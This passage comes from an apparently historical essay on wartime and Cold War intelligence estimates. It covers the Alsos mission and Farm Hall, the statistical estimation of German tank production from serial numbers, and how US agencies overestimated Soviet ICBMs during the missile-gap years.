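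Britain had an informant in Berlin as well. Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian-born metallurgist, worked for the scientific publisher Springer and knew many of the leading German physicists. Arnold Kramish's biography, *The Griffin*, says Rosbaud sent reports out through Norway and told the British that the uranium work was not leading to a bomb. British intelligence has kept its files on him closed, so it is hard to say how much his reports influenced British estimates.

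The Danish physicist Niels Bohr gave the Americans contrary evidence. After reaching the United States in December 1943, he told Furman about Heisenberg's visit to him in September 1941. In a letter he drafted after the war but never sent, Bohr recalled a firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. Heisenberg remembered the conversation quite differently. Even if Bohr had understood him perfectly, his information was two years old, and the Germans had since changed course.

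Both allies had looked for a large program without finding one. The British took this as a sign that none existed, while the Americans worried that Germany might not need a large one. Oppenheimer told Furman that the Germans might have found a way to separate isotopes in a "kitchen sink". Groves thought they might make plutonium quickly by forcing Jewish prisoners to work without protection from radiation. A small plant could easily have escaped both searches, so the disagreement was largely about whether there was a cheap way to make a bomb. The British were right, and by 1944 the Americans had good reason to agree, since they were spending a fortune on their own plants because they had found no cheap way to do it.

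Rovner still finds the American error reasonable. The Allies were already committed to destroying the Nazi government, so a false alarm would do little harm compared with overlooking a real bomb. It did do some harm, including the deaths of civilians on the Norwegian ferry.

### Alsos and the Strasbourg papers

In the middle of 1943 John Lansdale, Groves's head of security, concluded that the only way to be reasonably sure about the German program was to send people into the laboratories as soon as the army captured them. This led to the Alsos mission, a small group of soldiers and scientists who travelled just behind the front line and sometimes slightly ahead of it. Officially it investigated all enemy science, to avoid drawing attention to uranium. Groves disliked the name, which is Greek for "grove", but kept it because he thought changing it would attract even more attention.

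The mission learned almost nothing in southern Italy in the winter of 1943–44, and Groves regarded that trip as a rehearsal. He kept its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, for the mission to France, and the wartime research office provided Goudsmit as chief scientist. Goudsmit was Dutch by birth, spoke German and French, and had known Heisenberg since 1925. He knew nothing about the progress of the Manhattan Project, so he could not reveal it if the Germans caught him.

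In Paris that August, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot told the mission that the Germans had made little progress with uranium. Joliot was right, but Goudsmit thought he had no way of knowing. In Brussels, a mining company's uranium manager gave the mission more worrying information. Germany had bought less than a ton of refined uranium a month before the war, but since June 1940 it had taken more than 1,000 tons, or roughly 20 tons a month. Dutch scientists at the Philips laboratory in Eindhoven then said that the firm had built equipment for atomic research and sent it to the University of Strasbourg. A course catalogue listed three German nuclear physicists as teaching there.

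Pash entered Strasbourg on 25 November 1944. The physicists seemed to have fled, but the next day he found one of the three, Rudolf Fleischmann, and five other German scientists in the city hospital, dressed as medical staff. They refused to say anything useful. Another of the three, Heisenberg's close colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, had gone. He and the others had left thousands of papers in their offices and homes.

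Goudsmit arrived on 3 December and began reading. The most useful papers were unclassified letters and memos between colleagues, full of gossip and minor indiscretions, which sometimes identified people only by first name. One sheet of notepaper gave the address and telephone number of Heisenberg's institute in Hechingen. Other papers showed that the Germans had not separated uranium-235 in any useful quantity. In August 1944 they were still unsure how to design a reactor and were some way from a chain reaction, which the Americans had achieved in December 1942. Goudsmit concluded that the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940, and that their work was still on an academic scale.

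The casual tone of the letters made them more convincing. To fake them, the Germans would have had to invent extensive small talk between people Goudsmit knew and leave it where they hoped someone like him would read it. The letters could not rule out a separate team unknown to the correspondents. This did not much trouble Goudsmit, who believed that only Heisenberg could be the brains of a German uranium project. He was right that there was no hidden team, but he was relying on the same admiration for Heisenberg that had helped cause the panic.

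Bush was persuaded at once. When Eisenhower's chief of staff asked whether the army should accept more casualties to finish the war before Germany had a bomb, Bush told him that the army could take another couple of years if necessary. Groves was more guarded, writing in March 1945 that the papers tended to confirm that the Germans were "now behind us", and the discovery didn't slow the Manhattan Project.

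Some doubt must have remained after Strasbourg, because on 18 December the OSS agent Moe Berg attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich with a pistol in his pocket. Furman had told him to kill Heisenberg if he became convinced that Germany was close to a bomb. Berg heard nothing to convince him and did not shoot. Houghton says that this permanently dispelled any remaining doubt, though one university lecture seems too little evidence for that.

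### Haigerloch and Farm Hall

In April 1945 the mission reached the places named in the Strasbourg letters. At Haigerloch, near Hechingen, it found the pit of the last German reactor experiment in a cave under a church. The physicists had hung 664 cubes of uranium in heavy water there and seen the neutrons multiply, but they would have needed a reactor about 50 percent larger to sustain a chain reaction. The Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission (Europe)* reports that the mission also captured most of the key scientists and thousands of research documents.

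That month an Allied team also found the missing Belgian uranium, about 1,100 tons of ore, at Stassfurt in central Germany. Groves writes in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, that he told Marshall the find seemed to remove any possibility of a German bomb during the war. He had not felt sure while the ore was missing.

The British then held ten of the scientists for six months at Farm Hall, an English country house fitted with hidden microphones. On 6 August 1945 an officer told them about Hiroshima. "I don't believe a word of the whole thing," said Heisenberg. Otto Hahn, the co-discoverer of fission, had thought a bomb would take another twenty years. After the nine o'clock news convinced them, the chemist Paul Harteck said that the Americans had employed a hundred times as many people as the Germans had.

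Later that night Heisenberg tried to explain to Hahn how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. He reasoned that a powerful explosion requires about 10²⁴ fissions, which takes 80 doublings, since 2⁸⁰ ≈ 10²⁴. A neutron travels about 6 centimetres between collisions. If it moves at random, 80 steps carry it about √80 × 6 ≈ 54 centimetres from where it began, so he took that as the bomb's radius. He estimated the weight at about a ton, though a uranium sphere of that size would weigh about twelve. His method wrongly assumes that neutrons must stay inside the bomb for all 80 steps. A chain reaction needs only slightly more than one neutron from each fission, on average, to cause another fission before escaping. In 1941 the MAUD Committee had estimated that a bomb would need 25 pounds of uranium-235.

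Heisenberg worked out a much better answer within days, so the mistake suggests that he had never worked on the problem seriously and does not prove that it was beyond him. Gottstein, who is sympathetic to Heisenberg, says that Heisenberg had refrained from calculating a precise value and was relieved when the scale of the task spared him a moral decision about building the bomb.

The recordings are less reliable about motives. On the first evening, von Weizsäcker said he believed the physicists had failed because they had not wanted to succeed. Hahn replied that he didn't believe it, and the physicist Erich Bagge privately called it absurd. *Bomb Apologetics* describes the claim that they had kept the bomb from Hitler as a self-serving story the men came up with after hearing the news. Heisenberg's memories were inconsistent. On 6 August he recalled assuring a Foreign Office man, about a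 year earlier, that an American uranium bomb on Dresden was impossible. The next day he recalled telling an SS official in July 1944 that an American bomb was absolutely possible.

The Germans' surprise is better evidence because they had no time to prepare it. It also shows that they had misjudged the Americans at least as badly as the Americans had misjudged them. On 7 August von Weizsäcker inferred from a newspaper that the Allies still had no reactor, and took comfort in thinking that German work would be valuable to the Allies.

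Germany ended the war without a working reactor, a useful quantity of bomb material or a nearly complete bomb design. Heisenberg later estimated that it had spent about 5 million marks on nuclear research, compared with perhaps 200 or 300 million on rockets.

### Did central control make the difference?

Houghton thinks the intelligence effort against Germany succeeded because one man, Groves, ran it. Before he took over, the spies didn't know what to look for, and the scientists who did know had no idea how to spy. The army, navy and OSS intelligence services barely cooperated. Groves put collection, analysis and the briefing of leaders under a single command, with experts on hand at every stage. After the war the government broke this organisation up, and its successors expected the first Soviet bomb in 1953, four years after the Soviets actually tested one. Houghton blames that failure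 largely on the break-up.

Jackson and colleagues are not persuaded by this. Timothy McDonnell argues that the Americans could be confident about Germany only after an invasion gave them its scientists and laboratories, and nobody was going to invade the Soviet Union. Nancy Gallagher adds that a tightly run organisation tends to absorb its leader's biases, and Groves was among those most certain that the Soviets would be slow to build a bomb. Rovner says that centralising intelligence helps only if someone in the system already has a better estimate that isn't reaching officials. He sees no sign that anyone inside the government had a better estimate in the late 1940s. Scientists outside the government did, but officials had stopped listening to them.

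The wartime dates support the reviewers' view. Groves had full control from September 1943, but for the next fourteen months his organisation could not tell whether Germany was close to a bomb. Goudsmit had an answer within days of reaching the Strasbourg papers in November 1944, although the organisation's structure had hardly changed. The British, meanwhile, had made a more accurate estimate independently of Groves.

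But Rovner probably goes too far when he suggests that any decent detective could have answered the mission's questions. A detective could have found Fleischmann in the hospital, but he would have understood little of a friendly letter about reactor experiments with half the names missing, and might well have left it for the next unit to burn. Groves's organisation had put a physicist who knew the letter-writers within a few days' reach of their desks, with a list of which ones to search. That was an achievement of central planning, but it depended on an army taking the city first.

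## Estimating production from serial numbers

The Allies knew that Germany was making tanks but not how many, and in the first years of the war their estimates were several times too high. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) explains why. Analysts either took German output from before the war and assumed it had grown as British or American output had, or estimated the size of the German army and multiplied it by the equipment each unit was supposed to have. Spies and prisoners described particular factories, but their reports conflicted so much that analysts could find support for any figure and usually relied on what seemed reasonable.

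From early 1943, the Economic Warfare Division, a small group at the American embassy in London, used serial numbers to estimate how much German factories were producing. The factories stamped the numbers on nearly everything they made so that the army could order the right spare parts and trace faulty equipment to its maker. A tribute reprinted in the Survey of Current Business (2021) credits the tank estimates to Richard Ruggles, a Harvard-trained economist. Economists did a lot of this sort of work during the war. *The Contribution of Economists to Military Intelligence During World War II* (Guglielmo, 2008) describes others who estimated enemy casualties or helped choose bombing targets.

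### Tyres

The group began with tyres because the British had already copied the markings from about 2,000 of them, taken from aircraft shot down over Britain and from supply dumps in North Africa. Each tyre bore its maker's name, a serial number and two letters that stood for the month and year of manufacture. Makers used letters to keep customers from learning how old a tyre was, but they were not hard to decode. When the analysts sorted one maker's tyres by serial number, the month letters fell into order. Fulda's twelve letters spelled "Fulda Munster", and Dunlop's spelled "Dunlop Arbeit" backwards.

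Once the analysts knew which serial numbers a maker had used each month, they could calculate its monthly output. They estimated total production in early 1943 at 175,500 tyres a month. German records later showed a monthly average of 186,100 for that year. Allied agencies using other methods had estimated between 900,000 and 1.2 million a month. The first tyre study was based on a sample of about 0.3 percent of the tyres Germany had made.

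### From a few numbers to a total

Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to an unknown total N. Outsiders read the numbers on k tanks chosen at random, and the largest is m. As an estimate of N, m is correct only if the sample includes the last tank, and otherwise it is too low. Because m is never too high, the errors don't cancel out.

*The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) explains the correction in terms of gaps. The k sampled numbers divide the range from 1 to m into k gaps, counting the stretch below the smallest number. Together these gaps hold the m − k numbers that nobody has seen, so the average gap is (m − k)/k, or m/k − 1. In a random sample the stretch above m should be about as long as the other gaps, so the estimate adds one average gap to m:

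estimate of N = m + (m/k − 1) = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

The same formula comes from calculating the average value of m. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. If m is the largest number in the sample, the other k − 1 numbers must come from the m − 1 below it, so the probability of that result is C(m − 1, k − 1) ÷ C(N, k). Averaging m over these probabilities gives k(N + 1)/(k + 1). Setting this equal to the observed m and solving for N gives m(1 + 1/k) − 1. The estimate is therefore correct on average. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (2023) credits the statistician Leo Goodman with deriving it as the estimator that varies least among those that are correct on average.

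Suppose outsiders see the serial numbers 14, 68, 92, 131 and 187. Counting from 1, the gaps contain 13, 53, 23, 38 and 55 unseen numbers, an average of 36.4, so the estimate is 187 + 36.4, or about 223. Doubling the average of the five serial numbers and subtracting 1 gives about 196. This method is also correct on average, but its estimates vary more from sample to sample and can be smaller than a number someone has already seen.

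N must be at least 187, and the sample also gives a plausible upper bound. If there were 340 tanks, each number in the sample would have a 55 percent chance of being 187 or lower, and all five would be that low only about 5 percent of the time. In general, the chance that all k numbers are no higher than m is about (m/N)^k. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95 percent upper bound of m ÷ 0.05^(1/k), which here is about 340.

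The next table shows how quickly the typical error shrinks as k grows. The typical error is the standard deviation of the estimate as a share of N, which is about 1/√(k(k + 2)) when N is large.

| Numbers seen (k) | Estimate | 95% upper bound | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2m | 20m | 58% |
| 2 | 1.5m | 4.5m | 35% |
| 5 | 1.2m | 1.8m | 17% |
| 10 | 1.1m | 1.35m | 9% |
| 20 | 1.05m | 1.16m | 5% |

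Doubling the sample roughly halves the error. With an ordinary average, such as the average height of a population, halving the error takes a sample four times as large.

Bayes' rule gives a probability for every possible total. If every total up to some very high limit starts out equally likely, the updated probability of each N from m upwards is proportional to 1 ÷ C(N, k). For the five numbers above, the median is about 221, close to the first estimate. But the mean is 248 and the 95 percent upper bound is about 392, because the starting assumption gives a lot of weight to very large totals. An analyst who knew something about the factories could start from a better assumption, which would noticeably change the estimate when only a few tanks had been captured.

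### What the tanks showed

Most of the tank numbers came from captured paperwork, including log books, repair records and lists of the tanks that particular units held. The group collected about 1,200 chassis numbers this way. The accepted Allied estimate at the time was that Germany had built about 40,000 tanks, including 18,000 in 1942. In its first report, the group put the total at no more than 14,000 and the 1942 figure at 3,400.

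After the war Ruggles and Brodie compared estimates for three months with the records of the German armaments ministry.

| Month | Tanks built, by German records | Serial-number estimate | Conventional estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

Even the worst serial-number estimate in the table (39 percent too high) is much closer than the best conventional one (four and a half times the true figure). The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the conventional figures come from a British and American summary of August 1942, while the serial-number group made its estimates retrospectively, in 1943 or later. But the accepted figure for 1942 had hardly changed by the time the group made its first tank report, so hindsight probably explains little of the difference.

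Gearbox serial numbers were more useful than chassis numbers. They ran in one or two unbroken series for each type of tank, so the group could update an estimate from one or two recently built tanks, after allowing for replacement gearboxes. By January 1945 the group knew how many Panthers, the newest medium tank, Germany had built in November.

The group had even less equipment to work from when it estimated Panther production before D-Day. The army had heard rumours of large numbers of Panthers, but the British had only two to examine, one captured in Italy and one supplied by the Russians. Each tyre on their wheels carried the number of its mould. On the Russian tank these numbers ran only from 1 to 9, and each appeared several times, so the factory plainly had nine moulds. On the other tank, about 20 tyres from one maker had mould numbers as high as 77. The formula gives 77 × 1.05 − 1,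 or about 80 moulds, and the analysts reached the same figure from the average gap between the numbers.

British manufacturers told the analysts how many wheels a mould could produce, and the analysts subtracted a share for replacements. As a check, they compared the numbers of moulds and tanks for other German types. Both methods gave an estimate of about 270 Panthers a month in February 1944, and the true figure was 276. The estimate was this close partly by luck, since the calculation assumed that the wheel factories were working at full capacity. Still, the army learned before the invasion that it would meet more Panthers than it had expected.

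### Broken series and unrepresentative samples

The formula assumes that the factory uses every number in order, that outsiders know where the numbering starts, and that their sample is roughly random. Each of these assumptions failed in at least one part of German industry.

Chassis numbers had gaps because the authorities allotted each manufacturer bands of numbers that it did not always use up, and because each new model began at a new hundred. The analysts noticed that 42 percent of the Mark II numbers they had seen fell in the first quarter of a hundred, and only 10 percent in the last. If the factories used every number in the first quarter, these shares suggest that only about 60 percent of all the numbers belonged to real tanks. Treating the series as unbroken would have produced a large overestimate of production, so the analysts corrected for the unused numbers and checked the result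 against engine numbers.

After 1940 the Germans also replaced the names of tank makers with three-letter codes. This made it harder to tell which factories mattered but did not hide total output. The disguise was often careless. Krupp's Magdeburg plant filed its name off the old nameplates and stamped the code on the same plates. Other firms kept their distinctive lettering, and the army's inspectors went on using their old numbered stamps. One of these stamps, on the nozzle of a test rocket that had fallen in Sweden, eventually led the analysts to an ammunition maker in Magdeburg, because they had traced artillery shells with the same stamp to that firm.

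Outsiders can undercount production when some units belong to a second series of serial numbers that they haven't seen. The group's first report on the V-2, the ballistic missile that Germany fired at London and Antwerp, estimated that at least 670 had been made by mid-September 1944. Germany had made about 1,900. It had numbered many early rockets separately and used them up in tests, so they never landed in England or Belgium. For the later rockets, which all belonged to the series the analysts knew, estimates based on samples of no more than 25 rockets were all within 17 percent of actual production, and two were exactly right.

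When the series is known but its first number isn't, the estimate can use the smallest number in the sample, s, and becomes (m − s)(k + 1)/(k − 1) − 1. In the earlier example this gives about 258 instead of 223. Goodman worked on this problem in the early 1950s, and *Practical Techniques in Serial Number Analysis* describes how he tried his methods on 31 numbers from desks and bookshelves in his department at the University of Chicago. *Lessons from the German Tank Problem* (Clark, Gonye and Miller, 2021) also covers it. No formula can correct for a series if outsiders have seen none of it.

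Captured goods are not a random sample either. Aircraft tyres were about 15 percent of German production but nearly 60 percent of the first tyre sample, because so many came from aircraft shot down over England, so the analysts treated aircraft and truck tyres separately. They also worried that equipment from North Africa might not resemble what Germany was using in Russia, but were reassured that many units had brought theirs from the Russian front. The newest tanks had had the least time to reach the front and be captured, so the highest captured serial number reflected production some weeks earlier. The analysts used dates on the parts to estimate the delay. A tank captured in December with parts dated up to October had probably left the factory in November.

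They did much worse with assault guns, guns mounted on a tank chassis. Collectors in the field neglected these in favor of tanks, and the estimates for 1942 and 1943 were 71 and 62 percent too low. The numbers on the guns themselves indicated the right level of production, but the group did not adopt those figures.

The analysts overestimated production of the V-1 flying bomb, even though the numbering was sound, because they counted components rather than finished bombs. They did this because the bombs' assembly numbers were too complicated to use. They estimated that Germany had made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944, when it had probably completed no more than 6,000. Factories were making components on schedule, but there was too little sheet metal to assemble the bombs. The analysts saw at the time that their figures did not fit the launch rate, but they could not explain why.

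Ruggles and Brodie conclude that more than 90 percent of their estimates were close enough to be useful, and that all the large errors were underestimates. The chart behind this conclusion leaves out flying bombs because there were no reliable official figures for them. Ruggles had also played a leading part in the method they were assessing. Even so, German records strongly support their estimates for tanks, tyres and half-tracked vehicles. Their estimate for trucks was 22 percent too high, but the earlier Allied estimate had been about two and a half times the official figure.

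### Soviet bombers

The same technique might have helped in the 1950s, when American agencies greatly overestimated the Soviet heavy bomber force, but there is no sound evidence that they used it. CIA's *Development of Economic Intelligence* (1973) describes a calculation based on factory floor space, labour, aircraft weight and how many months a plant had been working, adjusted for workers getting faster with experience. CIA's *Quarterly Estimate of the Production of Aircraft in the Sino-Soviet Bloc* (1956) put production of the Bison bomber at no more than 27 by the end of 1955. Censors have removed the main basis for that figure, but the supporting evidence is that observers had seen few Bisons at the Moscow plant. The missing passages could concern markings, though nothing in the released text suggests it.

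According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, apparently the same ten Bison bombers flew past in different formations at an air display in 1955. Western observers thought they saw at least 20 and reasoned that the whole force might be as large as 40. If they had been able to read genuine serial numbers on the aircraft, they would have recognised the ones that flew past more than once.

By 1957 the agency was relying on deliveries it had observed. CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* warns that the resulting figures should count as minimums. Like m on its own, a count of sightings can fall short of the true total, and without serial numbers there are no gaps between them from which to estimate how much to add.

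Estimating production from serial numbers requires many similar products, numbered in some order, that outsiders can get hold of. The Allies could examine German tanks that broke down on battlefields and V-2s that came down in London, but Soviet bombers stayed at Soviet bases. The method would not have worked for the single reactor at Haigerloch, and it was little use for Soviet missiles, which American analysts had to count mainly from photographs and factory capacity.

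A producer that knows about the method can also defeat it fairly easily by giving its products random serial numbers and keeping a private list of what they mean. Looking up each part is inconvenient, which may be why so few producers did this before they knew what others could infer from the numbers. *Generalizing the German Tank Problem* (2022) notes that companies now often generate serial numbers by formula to hide how much they sell.

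## Counting missiles from photographs and factory capacity: the missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead of the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads from one country to the other. They called this supposed lead the missile gap. In February 1960, American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, but it had about four by then. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the United States never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union during these years.

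The agencies were mostly right about the missile itself. Radar and radio receivers picked up nearly every successful test flight, and in August 1957 a U-2 photographed the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan. Analysts could work out the missile's range, size and guidance from this evidence. They had very little evidence of how many missiles the factories had made or where the army had put them.

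### Where the number 500 came from

The largest estimate came in December 1957, two months after Sputnik. The agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to a 1968 paper by the CIA officer Howard Stoertz that is included in CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

In a chapter in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection, the journalist Fred Kaplan argues that the figure was left over from the bomber gap. By his account, American targeting studies had suggested that the Soviet Union would need about 500 long-range bombers to destroy all its supposed targets, and Air Force intelligence had projected a fleet of about that size. CIA economists then noticed the tail numbers in photographs of Bison bombers near their Moscow factory. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15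 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was probably building Bisons in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed batches of ten. If Kaplan is right, the economists used roughly the same method on bombers that Ruggles's group had used on tanks, though the CIA's released production estimates don't confirm this.

When the estimate of Soviet bombers proved too high, analysts did not change their minds about what Soviet leaders wanted. They supposed that Moscow had switched its effort to missiles, so they took the shortfall in bombers as support for the missile estimate. By Kaplan's account, Air Force intelligence simply reused its figure of 500 for missiles.

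### Too few tests

A country about to deploy hundreds of missiles should be testing them often. By August 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force officer, worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas missile. Convair had found that a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. Lanphier saw that the count of six tests and the forecast of hundreds of missiles could not both be right, and decided that CIA officers were hiding the true number of tests from their director, Allen Dulles.

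Senator Stuart Symington took the complaint to Dulles and then to President Eisenhower. An interagency committee looked for the missing tests and found none. It guessed that Lanphier's informants had been including tests of shorter-range missiles. The agencies could also have resolved the contradiction by abandoning their estimate of hundreds of missiles, but they took three more years to do that.

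A panel of outside experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had expected 20 to 30 Soviet missile tests between its November 1958 meeting and July 1959, but there were 15. That year the panel concluded that the Soviet program was moving at a deliberate pace and was not a crash effort, though it still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

### What one factory could make

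In early 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. American analysts believed him but couldn't find the factory, so they calculated what a large factory should be able to produce. Kaplan says the Air Force measured floor space in U-2 photographs, assumed the Soviets used it efficiently, and added more factories to its estimate once the first had reached peak output.

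CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), an annex to the June 1961 estimate, has a more modest version with only one factory. The factory starts in early 1959 and takes about 18 months to reach a peak of 10 to 15 missiles a month. If output rises steadily from nothing, it averages half the peak rate during those 18 months. With another 12 months at the peak, the total by mid-1961 is

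The lower rate gives 18 × 5 + 12 × 10 = 210 missiles, and the higher rate gives 18 × 7.5 + 12 × 15 = 315.

The analysts' own figure was 200 to 300 missiles. They subtracted those needed for tests, training and space launches, which left 125 to 200 for the armed forces. They also assumed that the Soviets would keep three missiles for every two launchers and have two months' production in transit, which leaves enough for about 70 to 115 launchers.

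This is a reasonable calculation of what a factory could produce if its government ordered it to run at full speed, but nobody knew whether the Soviet government had given that order. The analysts admitted that they could not support a firm estimate of production, and they thought launch sites took longer to build than missiles anyway.

Khrushchev's announcement was largely a bluff. The Arms Control Association quotes what he told his son about it: "The important thing was that Americans believed in our power." Soviet secrecy kept outsiders from visiting the factories, so they could not easily show that he was exaggerating.

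### What Soviet leaders were supposed to want

The estimators had to guess at the Soviet Union's goals to predict how many of the missiles it could build it would actually build. In NIE 11-8-59, the February 1960 estimate now available as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, they calculated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to destroy the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American nuclear bomber force. Building that many would have required a crash program, and there was no sign of one. Even then, the United States could still have struck back. Most of the agencies therefore expected a smaller force that would deter an American attack or allow the Soviets to strike first if they expected one.

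Air Force intelligence thought the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and would keep building until they had it. It projected 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963 and 880 a year later.

By August 1960 the agencies had conceded, in an estimate reproduced in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, that such calculations were too sensitive to their assumptions to be a reliable guide to Soviet goals. Another weakness, according to the June 1961 annex, was that the analysts had used American standards to decide which targets were worth hitting and how much damage was enough. These seemingly technical calculations therefore relied on mirror imaging, the assumption that Soviet planners would think like American ones.

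### The estimates and the true number

The next table compares the estimates with the actual number of launchers, as CIA analysts later worked it out. The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and most of the later figures come from Bird and Bird.

| Estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles, possibly by mid-1960 | – | – |
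| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | – | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | – | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | – | 200 |
| June 1961, main text | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
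| September 1961 | 10–25 (at that date) | – | – |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

The dates when individual launch pads became operational support the figure of four. According to RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the history of Soviet rocketry, the first pad at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, became operational in December 1959, the second in April 1960, and two more on 15 July 1961. With the two pads at Tyuratam, the Soviet Union had four at the beginning of July 1961 and six by the end of the month. The CIA may have counted a different four, but if these dates are right, the total was no higher than six.

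The February 1960 projection for mid-1961 was therefore 35 to 50 times too high. It was also the first to estimate what the Soviets would probably deploy, rather than what they could deploy. When Dulles testified in January 1960, senators demanded to know why the basis for the estimates had changed. The new basis was the right one for judging what was likely, but it required knowing Soviet goals, which the agencies had guessed wrongly.

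### Looking for launch sites

The first Soviet ICBM, the R-7, was hard to hide. It was about twice as bulky as an Atlas, so only a railway could carry it far. Its liquid propellants could not be kept in its tanks for long, and each missile needed enough storage to hold the contents of at least five large railway tank cars. A launch site needed a rail spur, assembly buildings and heavy lifting equipment, and would take hundreds of men 18 to 24 months to build. Photographs of Tyuratam showed what the finished pads looked like.

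But the U-2 had covered only part of the Soviet Union. Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months during the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and partly in the hope of an arms agreement. On 1 May 1960 Francis Gary Powers flew a U-2 mission whose targets included Plesetsk. The Soviets shot him down, which ended flights over their territory.

That year an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected ICBM sites. It could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam. It rated four as possible, including Plesetsk, and twelve as undetermined, and doubted or rejected the rest. Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysis, found this baffling. Judging by American experience, a force of 500 missiles would have required up to half a million construction workers, and an effort that large should have left signs even where no aircraft had flown.

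The Air Force replied that the agencies were missing the evidence. Kaplan says that SAC intelligence officers showed photographs at briefings and claimed the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Army intelligence took the opposite view in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, arguing that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications" and that dismissing these as insufficient led to unrealistically high estimates.

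A hypothetical calculation shows why the Army had a point. The June 1961 estimate of 50 to 100 launchers implied 10 to 15 separate launch complexes. Suppose there were 12, and searchers had a 20 percent chance of confirming each one. The probability of confirming none would be 0.8¹², or about 7 percent, compared with 80 percent if there were one complex. An empty search would therefore be nearly twelve times as likely with one complex as with twelve, even with such poor coverage.

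The failure to find missile complexes would mean much less if they all lay in regions that no aircraft had photographed. The June 1961 estimate left open whether the lack of confirmed sites was due to poor coverage and Soviet security or to a small deployment. It still gave a best guess of 50 to 100 launchers, based largely on analysts' sense of the program's pace and of how much they had probably missed.

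They did identify Plesetsk and another northern site, Polyarnyy Ural, as complexes that had probably been operational since the start of 1960. They were right about Plesetsk, but the Soviets had abandoned construction at Polyarnyy Ural in 1959.

### How the question was closed

The Corona satellites provided the missing coverage by taking photographs from orbit and dropping the film to Earth in capsules. The first successful mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but analysts could still recognize launch complexes because they were large and had a known shape.

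Over the following year, analysts found evidence that the Soviets were developing a new ICBM. In October 1960 Moscow Radio announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into Tyuratam just afterwards, and then no tests for three months. They gradually worked out that a new type of ICBM had exploded on the ground and killed many people. Test flights in February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviets had a new missile, which was smaller than the R-7 and used fuel that could stay in its tanks. The new missile gave them a good reason to build only a few launchers for the R-7.

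A spy, Colonel Oleg Penkovsky of Soviet military intelligence, who first met British and American officers in April 1961, also told them that the great ICBM force was a bluff and hardly existed yet. He warned, though, that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. The June estimate has a footnote, probably drawn from his reports, in which senior Soviet officers dismiss claims of hundreds of missiles as "idle talk", but the estimators did not lower their main figure to match. Penkovsky was repeating what generals had told him, and the analysts could not check it independently until they had seen more of the country.

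By the summer, satellite photographs had shown that many of the suspected sites had nothing to do with ICBMs and that others were at an early stage of construction. On 6 September the CIA's acting director, Charles Cabell, told the White House in a note (reprinted in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 6*) that the figure of 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high". The CIA now believed that Soviet leaders had deliberately deployed only a few of their cumbersome first missiles while they worked on a better one. The Hyland panel met again that month and put the number of working launch pads at no more than 25.

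NIE 11-8/1-61, of 21 September, made the new estimate of 10 to 25 launchers official and predicted no marked increase in the months ahead. That forecast was fairly safe because a launch complex where work had just begun could not be ready for a year or more.

Analysts lowered the September estimate mostly by ruling out places where missiles might have been based. The estimate was roughly right because they had looked in enough of the places where a large force would have to be. They did not firmly identify even Plesetsk as an R-7 base until a satellite photographed it again in 1962. CIA's *ICBM Launch Complex Plesetsk, USSR* describes four rail-served pads there that resembled one of the pads at Tyuratam.

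### Why the Air Force still dissented

Air Force intelligence did not accept the September figures. It argued that the Soviets would deploy the R-7 as a stopgap until the new missiles were ready, and then build those much faster than the other agencies expected. It believed the Soviets were seeking superiority, and a government in a hurry would be unlikely to leave a working missile unused. About 80 percent of the R-7s launched in tests between 1957 and 1960 had performed properly in flight. Photographs that showed no missile sites also could not show what Soviet leaders would order next.

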